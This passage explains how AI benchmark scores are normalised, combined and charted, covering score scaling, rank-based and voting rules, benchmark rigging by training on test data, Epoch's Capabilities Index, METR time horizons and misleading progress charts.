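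With more models, a single weak one affects z-scores less than it affects scaling by the observed minimum and maximum. Suppose 20 models score 70, 71, 72 and so on up to 89, and another joins with a score of 10. The range becomes 4.2 times as large and the standard deviation 2.7 times as large. Even with z-scores, the new model therefore reduces the test's weight by well over half.

More complex indexes can shift in a similar way. Epoch AI fits its Capabilities Index to all models and benchmarks at once, and warns that a model's value may change slightly when other models or results are added, even if its own data stay the same. Reflection avoids this problem by using reference scores for Beam, so it can add another version of the model to the comparison without changing the scale. It uses normalised scores only to combine benchmarks, and compares versions on a single benchmark by their original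 scores.

### When a range acts as a weight

Fixed bounds also need care when a score has no natural end points. An Elo rating, which comes from head-to-head comparisons, is an example. Artificial Analysis includes one in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, for a test called AA-Briefcase that gives AI agents 91 tasks from simulated office projects. The rating combines comparisons of two models' work with the share of specific requirements that each model meets. Artificial Analysis converts it with the rule

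normalised score = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

where "clamp" means clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1. A rating of 500 becomes 0 and a rating of 2,500 becomes 1. The component has a weight of 15%, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 100 / 2000 × 15, or 0.75 points, to an index that runs to 100.

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. This lead raises the index by as much as 5 extra percentage points on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test that also has a weight of 15%. If Artificial Analysis had chosen a range of 1,000 Elo points instead of 2,000, the same lead would add 1.5 index points, as much as 10 percentage points on the coding test. The range therefore acts as a second weight, although the table of weights would show 15% in either case.

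A component's effect on the ranking also depends on how much of its range the models use. If all the models had ratings between 1,000 and 2,000, AA-Briefcase could separate them by at most 7.5 index points. A test with a weight of 10% could separate them by 8 points if their scores ran from 10% to 90%, so it would have slightly more influence despite its lower weight.

Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when it adds the model, so models added later do not change that model's contribution to the index. It also fixes the scale by giving GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort a rating of 1,000. But the size of the ratings still depends on how Artificial Analysis calculates them. Version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase introduced a new statistical fit that shifted the ratings but left the order of models largely the same. A shift of 40 Elo points changes the index by 0.3 points even if no model overtakes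 another on AA-Briefcase.

Artificial Analysis says it may update the rule's parameters as models improve. Moving the range to 1,000–3,000 would lower the index score of every model rated between 1,000 and 2,500 by 3.75 points without changing the gaps between them. Widening the range to 4,000 points would halve those gaps and the component's influence. Readers comparing index scores over time would need to know about either change.

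### Ranks and win rates

Ranking models avoids having to choose a floor or ceiling for any test. One can average each model's ranks across tests or calculate its mean win rate, the average share of rivals it beats. If there are no ties, both methods give the same order, as does the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for each place.

Averaging ranks is useful when tests use very different measures. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (Halady, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ranks six image models on 12 kinds of task, from finding objects to removing noise. Some tasks have scores between 0 and 1, while others use errors or measures of image quality with no upper limit. The paper averages the ranks to get an overall order without converting the scores to a common scale.

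Ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores, as Longjohn and colleagues point out. When estimating depth in a set of indoor photographs, the six models and the trivial baseline had errors of 1.48, 1.60, 1.75, 2.70, 2.73, 2.76 and 3.10. The gap between third and fourth place is about 30 times the gap between fourth and fifth, but both count as one rank. The baseline came second, with an error of 1.60, so a model that barely works can rank highly. Halady and colleagues found that none of the six models could rotate an image by 90 degrees when shown an example.

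Ranking also weights tests implicitly. Among the top 15 models in Stanford HAI's figures, the average gap between adjacent models was 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.5 points on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. A one-point gain would on average move a model past about three others on MMLU-Pro, but usually past one or none on the Berkeley test. A raw point therefore affects rank most where scores are closest together, which is often where chance variation decides the order.

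Ranks do not solve the problem of irrelevant models either. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models on MMLU's world history questions by accuracy, speed and the length of their answers. Claude 3 Opus came third on average rank and GPT-3.5 came fifth. They then added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all the others. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of those two, only Claude dropped a place for speed. In the new overall ranking, GPT-3.5 was fourth and Claude was fifth.

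The researchers found such flips in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects. They averaged only three rankings per subject, so losing one place in one ranking could matter a good deal. An average over dozens of tests should be less sensitive to adding one model, though adding several similar models could still change it.

A rule called pairwise majority does satisfy the independence condition. It compares two models at a time and prefers the one that wins on more tests or measures. The trouble is that the results can go round in a circle. Gordienko and colleagues give this example from MMLU's formal logic questions:

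| Model | Accuracy | Time per answer | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 s | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 s | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 s | 1.00 byte |

If shorter times and answers count as better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. No ranking can agree with all three results, because they form a cycle. A search over sets of three measures found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

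Cycles cannot occur if the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that one can line up the models so that each measure ranks one model first and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, accuracy might rank the largest model first, speed the smallest, and a third measure one in between. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them (41%) the rankings were single-peaked in every subject. Someone who wants to use pairwise majority can first check whether the rankings are single-peaked.

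### How hard is each rule to rig?

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many parts of a benchmark a developer would have to include in training to put a given model at the top. It uses results from 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on BBH, the collection of hard BIG-bench tasks, and assumes that training on a part raises the model's score there to 100% and changes nothing else. The table gives the median across all the models.

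| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BBH (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The average is easier to rig than the mean win rate because a big gain on one subject can make up for small deficits on many others. A model that trails the leader by an average of 10 points over 57 subjects needs 570 more points in total to catch up, which takes only 12 subjects if it can gain 50 points on each. Under mean win rate, beating every rival by 40 points on a subject counts the same as beating them by 1, so the developer has to cheat on many more subjects.

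Most of the models in these medians start far from the top. Models already near the top have the most to gain from cheating, and for them the effect of the choice of rule is less clear. On MMLU, training on at most five subjects would be enough to put 14% of models first by average score and 5% by mean win rate, but both figures have wide confidence intervals. On BBH, the shares were 0.98% and 0.49%, with pairwise majority lowest at 0.33%. The assumption of perfect scores also makes cheating look easier than it would be in practice.

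Gordienko and colleagues used accuracies without subtracting a guessing floor. Subtracting one would make tests with few options more attractive targets, because raising a two-option score from 60% to 100% adds 40 raw points but 80 normalised ones. The same rise on an open-ended test adds 40 points on either scale.

Mean win rate can be manipulated in another way, because it depends on which models take part. In the earlier example with observed bounds, C's developer could have won by entering D. The same weakness affects public leaderboards that rate models from users' votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leaderboard Hacking* that the usual statistical model behind such ratings behaves like a Borda count. In their experiments on public voting data, adding copies of an unrelated model raised some models by up to 15 places, though most gains were smaller.

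Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* originally ranked models by mean win rate because its tests used different measures. In 2025 its HELM Capabilities leaderboard used mean scores instead. Gordienko and colleagues report that HELM made the change because win rates depended on which models were in the comparison and small variations in scores could move them too much. A leaderboard that anyone can enter has good reason to use mean scores too. Mean win rate is more useful where the organisers control the list of models but worry about leaked questions.

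### Geometric and harmonic means

The ordinary average lets a high score on one test fully offset a low score on another. The geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) and the harmonic mean (n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals) give low scores more influence. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which proposed ranking AI systems with voting rules, noted that these two means can rank systems differently from the ordinary average.

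The table applies six rules to models A, B and C from the earlier example, before and after the weak model D joins.

| Rule | Winner without D | Winner with D |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average of raw scores | A | A |
| Geometric mean of raw scores | A | A |
| Harmonic mean of raw scores | B | B |
| Average after scaling by observed bounds | B | C |
| Average z-score | B | C |
| Average rank | Three-way tie | B and C tie |

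The geometric and harmonic means depend only on a model's own scores, so D has no effect on them. The geometric mean has another advantage when the floor is 0. Dividing all the scores on a test by a different ceiling multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of ceiling.

Subtracting a floor causes problems for the geometric and harmonic means, however, because neither handles negative scores sensibly and a single 0 makes the geometric mean 0. In Hugging Face's example, A has clipped scores of 0 and 4 and B has 10 and 0. Both would get a geometric mean of 0, so B's ten points on the open-ended test would not affect its average. The harmonic mean is undefined if a score is 0, although people usually treat it as 0.

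A common workaround is to replace very low scores with a small positive number, but the choice of that number can decide the ranking. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks, asks AI agents to make real software run faster. It divides the speed-up that an agent achieves by the speed-up from an expert's solution, so a ratio of 1 means that the agent matched the expert. It then takes the harmonic mean of the ratios, after raising any ratio below 0.001 to that value:

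score = 498 / (sum of 1 / ratio over all tasks)

A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum, and a task at the minimum of 0.001 adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and hit the minimum on the other one would score 498 / 1,497, or 0.33. Doing very well on another task can't compensate, since even an infinitely large ratio would only reduce that task's contribution from 1 to 0.

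*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of eight models that used the same agent software. The ten worst tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of a model's sum. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task with a ratio of 0.00134 made up 33.6% of the sum.

How the benchmark treats failures helps explain these figures. It counts a broken solution as no change to the program, which is a speed-up of 1. The ratio is then 1 divided by the expert's speed-up, and the task adds the expert's speed-up to the sum. The penalty for a failure therefore depends on how much faster the expert made the program. Failing a task adds 1.25 if the expert made the program 1.25 times faster, and 500 if the expert made it 500 times faster.

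To see how much this mattered, Chen and colleagues raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2. Six of the eight models changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs switched order. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third and GPT-5 from second to fifth, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first. Opus 4.6 had beaten the expert's solution on 258 tasks and Opus 4.5 on 212, so the new order better fits the results on most tasks.

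The researchers do not propose 0.5 as the correct minimum. A user who can't tolerate a few very slow programs may prefer the original score, in which those programs count heavily against the agent. But someone who wants to know how well an agent usually does would learn more from the median ratio or the number of tasks on which the agent matched the expert.

Chen and colleagues also compared the official SWE-fficiency ranking with that of GSO, a similar benchmark that scores an agent by the share of its 102 tasks on which the agent at least matches the expert. The two rankings disagreed on 9 of the 28 pairs. When they applied GSO's rule to the SWE-fficiency results, disagreements fell to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.76. Applying SWE-fficiency's rule to the available GSO results instead raised disagreements to 11 and lowered the correlation to 0.24. The scoring rule therefore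 explains part of the difference between the two leaderboards, and the rest must come from the tasks and how the agents did on them.

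## Do equal steps on a normalised scale mean equal progress?

Linear normalisation sets where a scale starts and ends but doesn't change the relative distances between scores. A rise from 20 to 30 may take far more improvement than a rise from 80 to 90, or far less. This matters little for ranking models on one test, but a great deal when someone uses a chart of scores to argue that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down.

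The spacing between scores depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose questions come in five levels of difficulty, and a model can answer everything up to its own level and nothing above it. The table shows how five models would score on two tests of 100 questions. One test has 20 questions at each level, and the other has 5, 10, 60, 20 and 5.

| Model's level | Evenly spread test | Test with 60 questions at level 3 |
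|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 |
| 3 | 60 | 75 |
| 4 | 80 | 95 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

Both columns show the same models, but on the second test the step from level 2 to level 3 looks like a breakthrough and the step from level 4 to level 5 looks like a plateau. Even the first test has equal steps only if the five levels are equally far apart, which is a judgement someone had to make.

Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that in most AI benchmarks, the designer's choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, so the size of a gain means little unless scores are proportional to the ability being measured. Lizka's example is FrontierMath, which had 300 problems in its first three tiers, so a 20-point gain there means 60 more solved problems. The model may have become better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill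 that 60 similar problems all required. One has to look at the problems to find out which.

Lizka still accepts such benchmarks for ranking models roughly and for checking whether a model has reached a milestone. Lizka also has fewer concerns about three kinds of measure. Some estimate a real quantity, such as an agent's profits or the time people save by using AI. Others use the activity's own units, such as Elo ratings in a game. A few benchmarks, such as GDPval, sample their tasks with unusual care. GDPval is meant to be a representative set of knowledge work tasks.

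Combining many benchmarks may not help much. Lizka suspects that their distortions are related, so 20 benchmarks with the same trend might count as only about three independent pieces of evidence. But Lizka does not know how distorted existing benchmarks are and would like someone to study this.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The scoring rule can distort a scale as much as the choice of questions can. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described some abilities of language models as emergent, meaning that only larger models had them. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, accuracy stayed near zero across several model sizes and then rose sharply. If abilities can appear this suddenly, developers will struggle to predict what their next model can do.

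Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the metric. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p. If only a completely correct answer earns credit, the model's expected score is p⁵.

| Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 32.8% |
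| 100% | 100% |

Each step adds 20 points to the share of correct digits. Under all-or-nothing marking, the first two steps together add less than 8 points to the score, and the last one adds 67. Subtracting a floor or dividing by a range can't make these gains equal.

Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, and found that performance improved steadily with model size. They also reported that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench appeared under just two metrics. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other gave credit only when the model assigned the highest probability to the right option.

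A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so for someone who needs correct sums the jump is real, even if the skill behind it grew gradually. Partial credit is more useful for predicting how well the next model will do, because it registers improvement that exact matching misses. But the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, even with metrics that gave partial credit, models stayed at chance until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold.

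### Log-odds

One common way to respace a percentage scale is to convert it to log-odds. For a success rate p, written as a fraction,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.20 and 10% becomes −2.20. A rise from 50% to 51% is a step of 0.04, but a rise from 98% to 99% is a step of 0.70, almost 18 times as large. The conversion treats the second rise as bigger because it halves the number of mistakes, while the first removes only one mistake in 50.

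On a multiple-choice test, one has to remove the guessing floor before taking log-odds. A raw score of 30% on a four-option test has log-odds of −0.85. After normalisation with a floor of 25%, the score is 6.7% and its log-odds are −2.64. The table shows how this affects two gains of 5 raw points.

| Raw gain on a four-option test | Step in log-odds, floor not removed | Step in log-odds, floor removed |
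|---|---|---|
| 30% to 35% | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 90% to 95% | 0.75 | 0.77 |

After the correction, the two gains are equal, because the first model doubles its distance from chance and the second halves its distance from a perfect score. Without it, the first gain looks less than a third as large as the second. A model that scores at or below chance has no log-odds after the correction, since 0 and negative numbers have no logarithm.

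The ceiling matters as much for high scores. On the same test, a raw score of 94% has log-odds of 2.44 if the ceiling is 100%, but 4.23 if errors in the answer key lower the ceiling to 95%. A small mistake in estimating the ceiling can therefore look like a large difference between strong models.

Log-odds also magnify chance variation near both ends of the scale. For a score of p on n questions without guessing, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1 / √(np(1 − p)). With 200 questions, that is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.51 at 98%. Going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the log-odds but takes only two more correct answers.

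### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Log-odds are at the heart of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, which resembles the statistics that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) draws an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and reverses the log-odds conversion. The same equation can therefore be written as

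log-odds of the score = α(C − D)

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
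| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same 10-point gain in capability adds 20 percentage points to the score on one benchmark and 47 on the other. A steep benchmark separates models of similar strength well but covers only a narrow range of capability.

Models tested on several benchmarks link the benchmarks' scales. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the first and model B scores 73%, so B is about 10 points more capable. On the second, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, so C is about 10 points above B. C is therefore about 20 points above A, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch does not know the slopes in advance, so it estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once, looking for the values that best fit all the scores.

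Those scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose them. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged. Doubling them all and halving every slope leaves α(C − D) unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, even though 150 is 15% more than 130.

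The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible combinations. According to Epoch AI, the index now covers 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation, because scores near the ends give little information about capability. Epoch also publishes a 90% interval for every model except the two anchor models, whose values are fixed by definition. The intervals describe each model's position relative to those two.

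To make their capability scores easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared them with task time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured in human working time. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The fit had an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. The log-odds of GPQA scores alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

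This is good evidence that the index measures something beyond the quirks of particular benchmarks, but it doesn't show that either scale has equal steps. Two measures can agree perfectly even if one rises in a straight line, suggesting steady progress, while the other doubles at regular intervals, suggesting explosive progress. Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the index's benchmarks, so a new comparison would not be fully independent.

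### Does the data or the formula set the spacing?

Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this equality comes from the assumed curve. With a logistic curve, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. A different curve would give different distances.

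Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. Lewis points out that it fitted about as well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868 for the two versions. Unlike the logistic curve, the straight line treats a step from 50% to 51% as equal to a step from 98% to 99%. The overall fit hardly helps to choose between them.

Lewis regards this as a fairly minor problem for the overall picture. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so changing the curve would mostly alter the gaps between particular models. In the original study, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many users had felt the reverse. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later gap feel smaller, or that sparse data made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis replies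 that the index's gaps need not match what people find impressive.

A more serious objection is that the benchmarks themselves change. The method assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. Designers also build new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If new tests favour the skills that new models happen to have, those models will seem to improve faster.

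According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Lewis notes that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards focus more on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. Part of the acceleration might therefore come from newer benchmarks testing the skills that reasoning models are trained in.

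Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since real acceleration combined with better benchmarks would look the same. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found a speed-up in several measures, but warned that it may not have extended to tasks whose answers are hard to check. An automatic search for accelerations is also weak evidence by itself. When Ho and colleagues ran theirs on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

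### Putting people on the same scale

Using a single capability number also means assuming that all test-takers find roughly the same things hard. This assumption works fairly well for language models. Ho and colleagues' predictions had an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Among the exceptions, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves working out where a photograph was taken.

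The method works much less well when people are included. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the original data as if they were models. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked above experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which were easy for them but had been hard for AI, while the experts had taken difficult science exams. Since the method estimates a test's difficulty largely from how models score on it, it overestimated average people's ability.

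Removing eight benchmarks that people find easy restored a plausible order, with average people scoring 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, experts in the relevant field 2.54 and top performers 4.53. But most groups had only two to four scores, and the order now held only for technical and scientific tests.

In 2026 the lab replaced each test-taker's single number with four skill scores, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Each benchmark has four weights, one for how much each skill counts. The method multiplies a test-taker's scores by these weights, adds the products, subtracts the benchmark's difficulty and feeds the result into the S-shaped curve. It can therefore represent a test-taker that is strong on science exams but weak on puzzles, which a single number cannot do.

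The four-skill version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-skill version. But only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without further assumptions, repeated runs gave different answers. The lab therefore required the estimates to rate experts at least as high as generalists on every skill, and favoured estimates that rated each new release in a model family above the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six.

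In most runs, the best models of August 2026 were above every human group on scientific knowledge. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed average people but not experts. The fluid intelligence result is out of date, because GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the benchmarks that define that skill.

Using four skills resolves the objection about ordering people and models, but not the one about equal steps, because the spacing on each scale still comes from the assumed curve. Anyone who wants a single overall number must also decide how much each skill should count.

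### Time as a unit

A scale in minutes or hours at least has a unit that people understand. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time that people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks, which mostly involve software, and gave the same tasks to models. It then fitted the curve

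probability of success = σ(α(ln h − ln t))

where t is the human time for a task and h is the model's time horizon. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Capabilities Index. The difference is that METR takes difficulty from human working time, while Epoch infers it from the models' scores. A horizon of two hours is also genuinely twice a horizon of one hour, because the scale has a real zero.

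But equal gains in minutes are not necessarily equal progress. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's horizon, yet it is 1.3 doublings, which looks ordinary. Lewis suggests that human working time grows exponentially as tasks get harder. If so, a doubling is a fairer unit of ability than an extra hour.

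Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

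The human times are uncertain too. METR's own staff were about ten times as fast as its outside testers on some tasks taken from METR's work, so whether a task takes two hours depends on who does it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number does not change the growth rate. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time but has not been tested.

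Time horizons can also hit a ceiling, as percentages do, if the test tasks are too short. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI R&D-relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

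Some of the new tasks call for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A long time horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't imply an equally long one on work that needs judgement.

The gap may be large in everyday research work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted Capabilities Index scores into time horizons at an 80% success rate and compared them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The conversion and the messiness of real work may both contribute to the difference, but we can't tell from the ratios alone how much each contributes.

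## How can charts of normalised scores mislead?

Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* is one of the most widely reproduced charts of AI progress. It draws a line for each of 12 benchmarks. Each line starts at −100, the score of an early AI system, and crosses 0 when a system matches human performance. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) published the original chart, whose lines started at −1, in *Dynabench* to show that models were overtaking people on new benchmarks within a few years, when it used to take decades. Kiela and others updated it in 2023 for the company Contextual AI.

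The formula is

plotted score = 100 × (raw score − human score) / |first AI score − human score|

The 2023 update uses the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark as the first AI score. If that score is below the human score, the update normalises results linearly so that the first AI score becomes −100 and the human score becomes 0.

The height of a line therefore depends heavily on how good the first system was. The table assumes that people score 90%.

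| First AI score | Rise from a five-point gain | Raw score plotted at −20 | Where a perfect score appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 88% | +100 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 82% | +25 |
| 20% | 7.1 | 76% | +14 |

A steep line may mean only that the first system was already close to human performance. A chance change of one point in the raw score would move the first line by 10 normalised points and the last by 1.4.

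The chart does show when the best system passed the human score. A system that equals the human score always appears at 0, so choosing a different first system changes a line's slope but not the date it crosses 0. The claim about years and decades is based on those dates, so the scaling doesn't undermine it.

The choice of human group matters more, because it can move the point where models cross the human level. On MMLU, for example, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, between the crowd workers' 34.5% and the experts' estimated 89.8%. If GPT-3 is the first system and experts are the human reference, a later model with 70% appears at −43. With crowd workers as the reference, the same model appears at +378. GPT-3 itself appears at +100 instead of −100, because the formula places the first system at −100 only if it scored below the human reference.

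The formula also works only for scores where higher is better. Suppose people misrecognise 5% of words in a speech test and the first system misrecognises 20%. Without flipping the sign, the line would start at +100 and fall as the systems improved.

Passing the human score on a benchmark is also weaker evidence of ability than the chart may suggest. Kiela and colleagues warned that models with superhuman scores still failed on simple examples written to challenge them. Models that scored over 90% on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another could not exceed 50% on the later rounds of ANLI, a similar test with questions people wrote to fool the models. These results are from 2021, but benchmarks still don't fully measure the abilities they are named after.

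Our World in Data makes that gap easier to overlook by labelling the lines with abilities. It labels MMLU "general knowledge tests" and HellaSwag, which asks how a described scene continues, "predictive reasoning". In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, Melanie Mitchell points out that a test with "reading comprehension" in its name need not test reading comprehension in general. The data also end in 2023, so a line that stops below 0 doesn't show how current models perform.

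Printing the first, human and latest raw scores beside each line would expose most of these problems, but would add 36 numbers to a chart with 12 lines. A chart could instead give each benchmark a small panel showing raw scores and a line at the human level. Readers could then see what happened on each benchmark, but would find it harder to compare when models passed the human level on different ones.

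### Percentages of a human score

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, uses a simpler scale in its chart of AI and human performance. It divides each year's best raw score by the human score, so 105% means 5% better than the human baseline. The first AI system no longer affects the line, but each benchmark still has its own maximum. The table applies this rule to raw scores from the chapter, except that the human score for OSWorld, a test of computer use, comes from Stanford HAI's online summary. MMMU is a set of college-level questions with pictures and diagrams.

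| Test | Best raw score | Human score | Percentage of human score | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 66.3% | 72.35% | 92% | 138% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.0% | 81.2% | 115% | 123% |
| MMMU | 88.2% | 88.6% | 99.6% | 113% |

A line that levels off at 113% of the human score could mean that models have stopped improving on OSWorld or that they have answered every MMMU question correctly. The bottom of the scale also varies, because a random guesser would get 31% of the human score on the four-option GPQA and about 0% on OSWorld.

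Marking the chance level and the highest possible score would settle both points. But the AI Index chart has 11 lines, so it would need up to 22 extra marks, and separate panels would probably be easier to read.

Readers can also mistake a scaled percentage for a raw score when someone quotes it without the baseline. The chapter says that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. These figures come from the scaled chart, where 100% is the human baseline. Elsewhere, the chapter puts the best raw score at about 76.8% in February 2026, with all models using the same agent software. If the human baseline were a raw score of 80%, for example, a raw score of 76.8% would appear as 96% on the scaled chart.

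VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* and The Decoder both reported a rise from 60% to nearly 100%, which sounds as though models could fix almost every fault. Writing "96% of the human score (76.8% of tasks)" prevents this misreading.

### Heat maps that colour each column separately

Setting 0 and 1 at the lowest and highest scores among the models being compared can make a tiny gap fill the whole chart. Raw scores of 91.0, 91.4 and 92.0 become 0, 0.4 and 1. If the test has 1,000 questions, each raw score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. On the new scale, a 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.7 in each direction, more than the gap between the best and worst models.

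A heat map shows a table of scores as colours, often using observed bounds for each column. The best model in a column gets the darkest colour and the worst gets the palest, however close their scores are. The two tests below would have identical colours.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Colour value in both columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.0 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 91.4 | 48 | 0.4 |
| C | 92.0 | 90 | 1 |

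Readers would see the same pattern of strength and weakness on both tests, although the models are nearly equal on the first and far apart on the second.

The remedy is to use one colour scale with fixed bounds for the whole table and print the raw score in each cell. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines for research on algorithms, recommends common reference points when comparing results across problems and suggests checking that a chart remains readable in greyscale. With fixed bounds, however, all three cells for test 1 look alike, so a small but real difference is visible only in the numbers.

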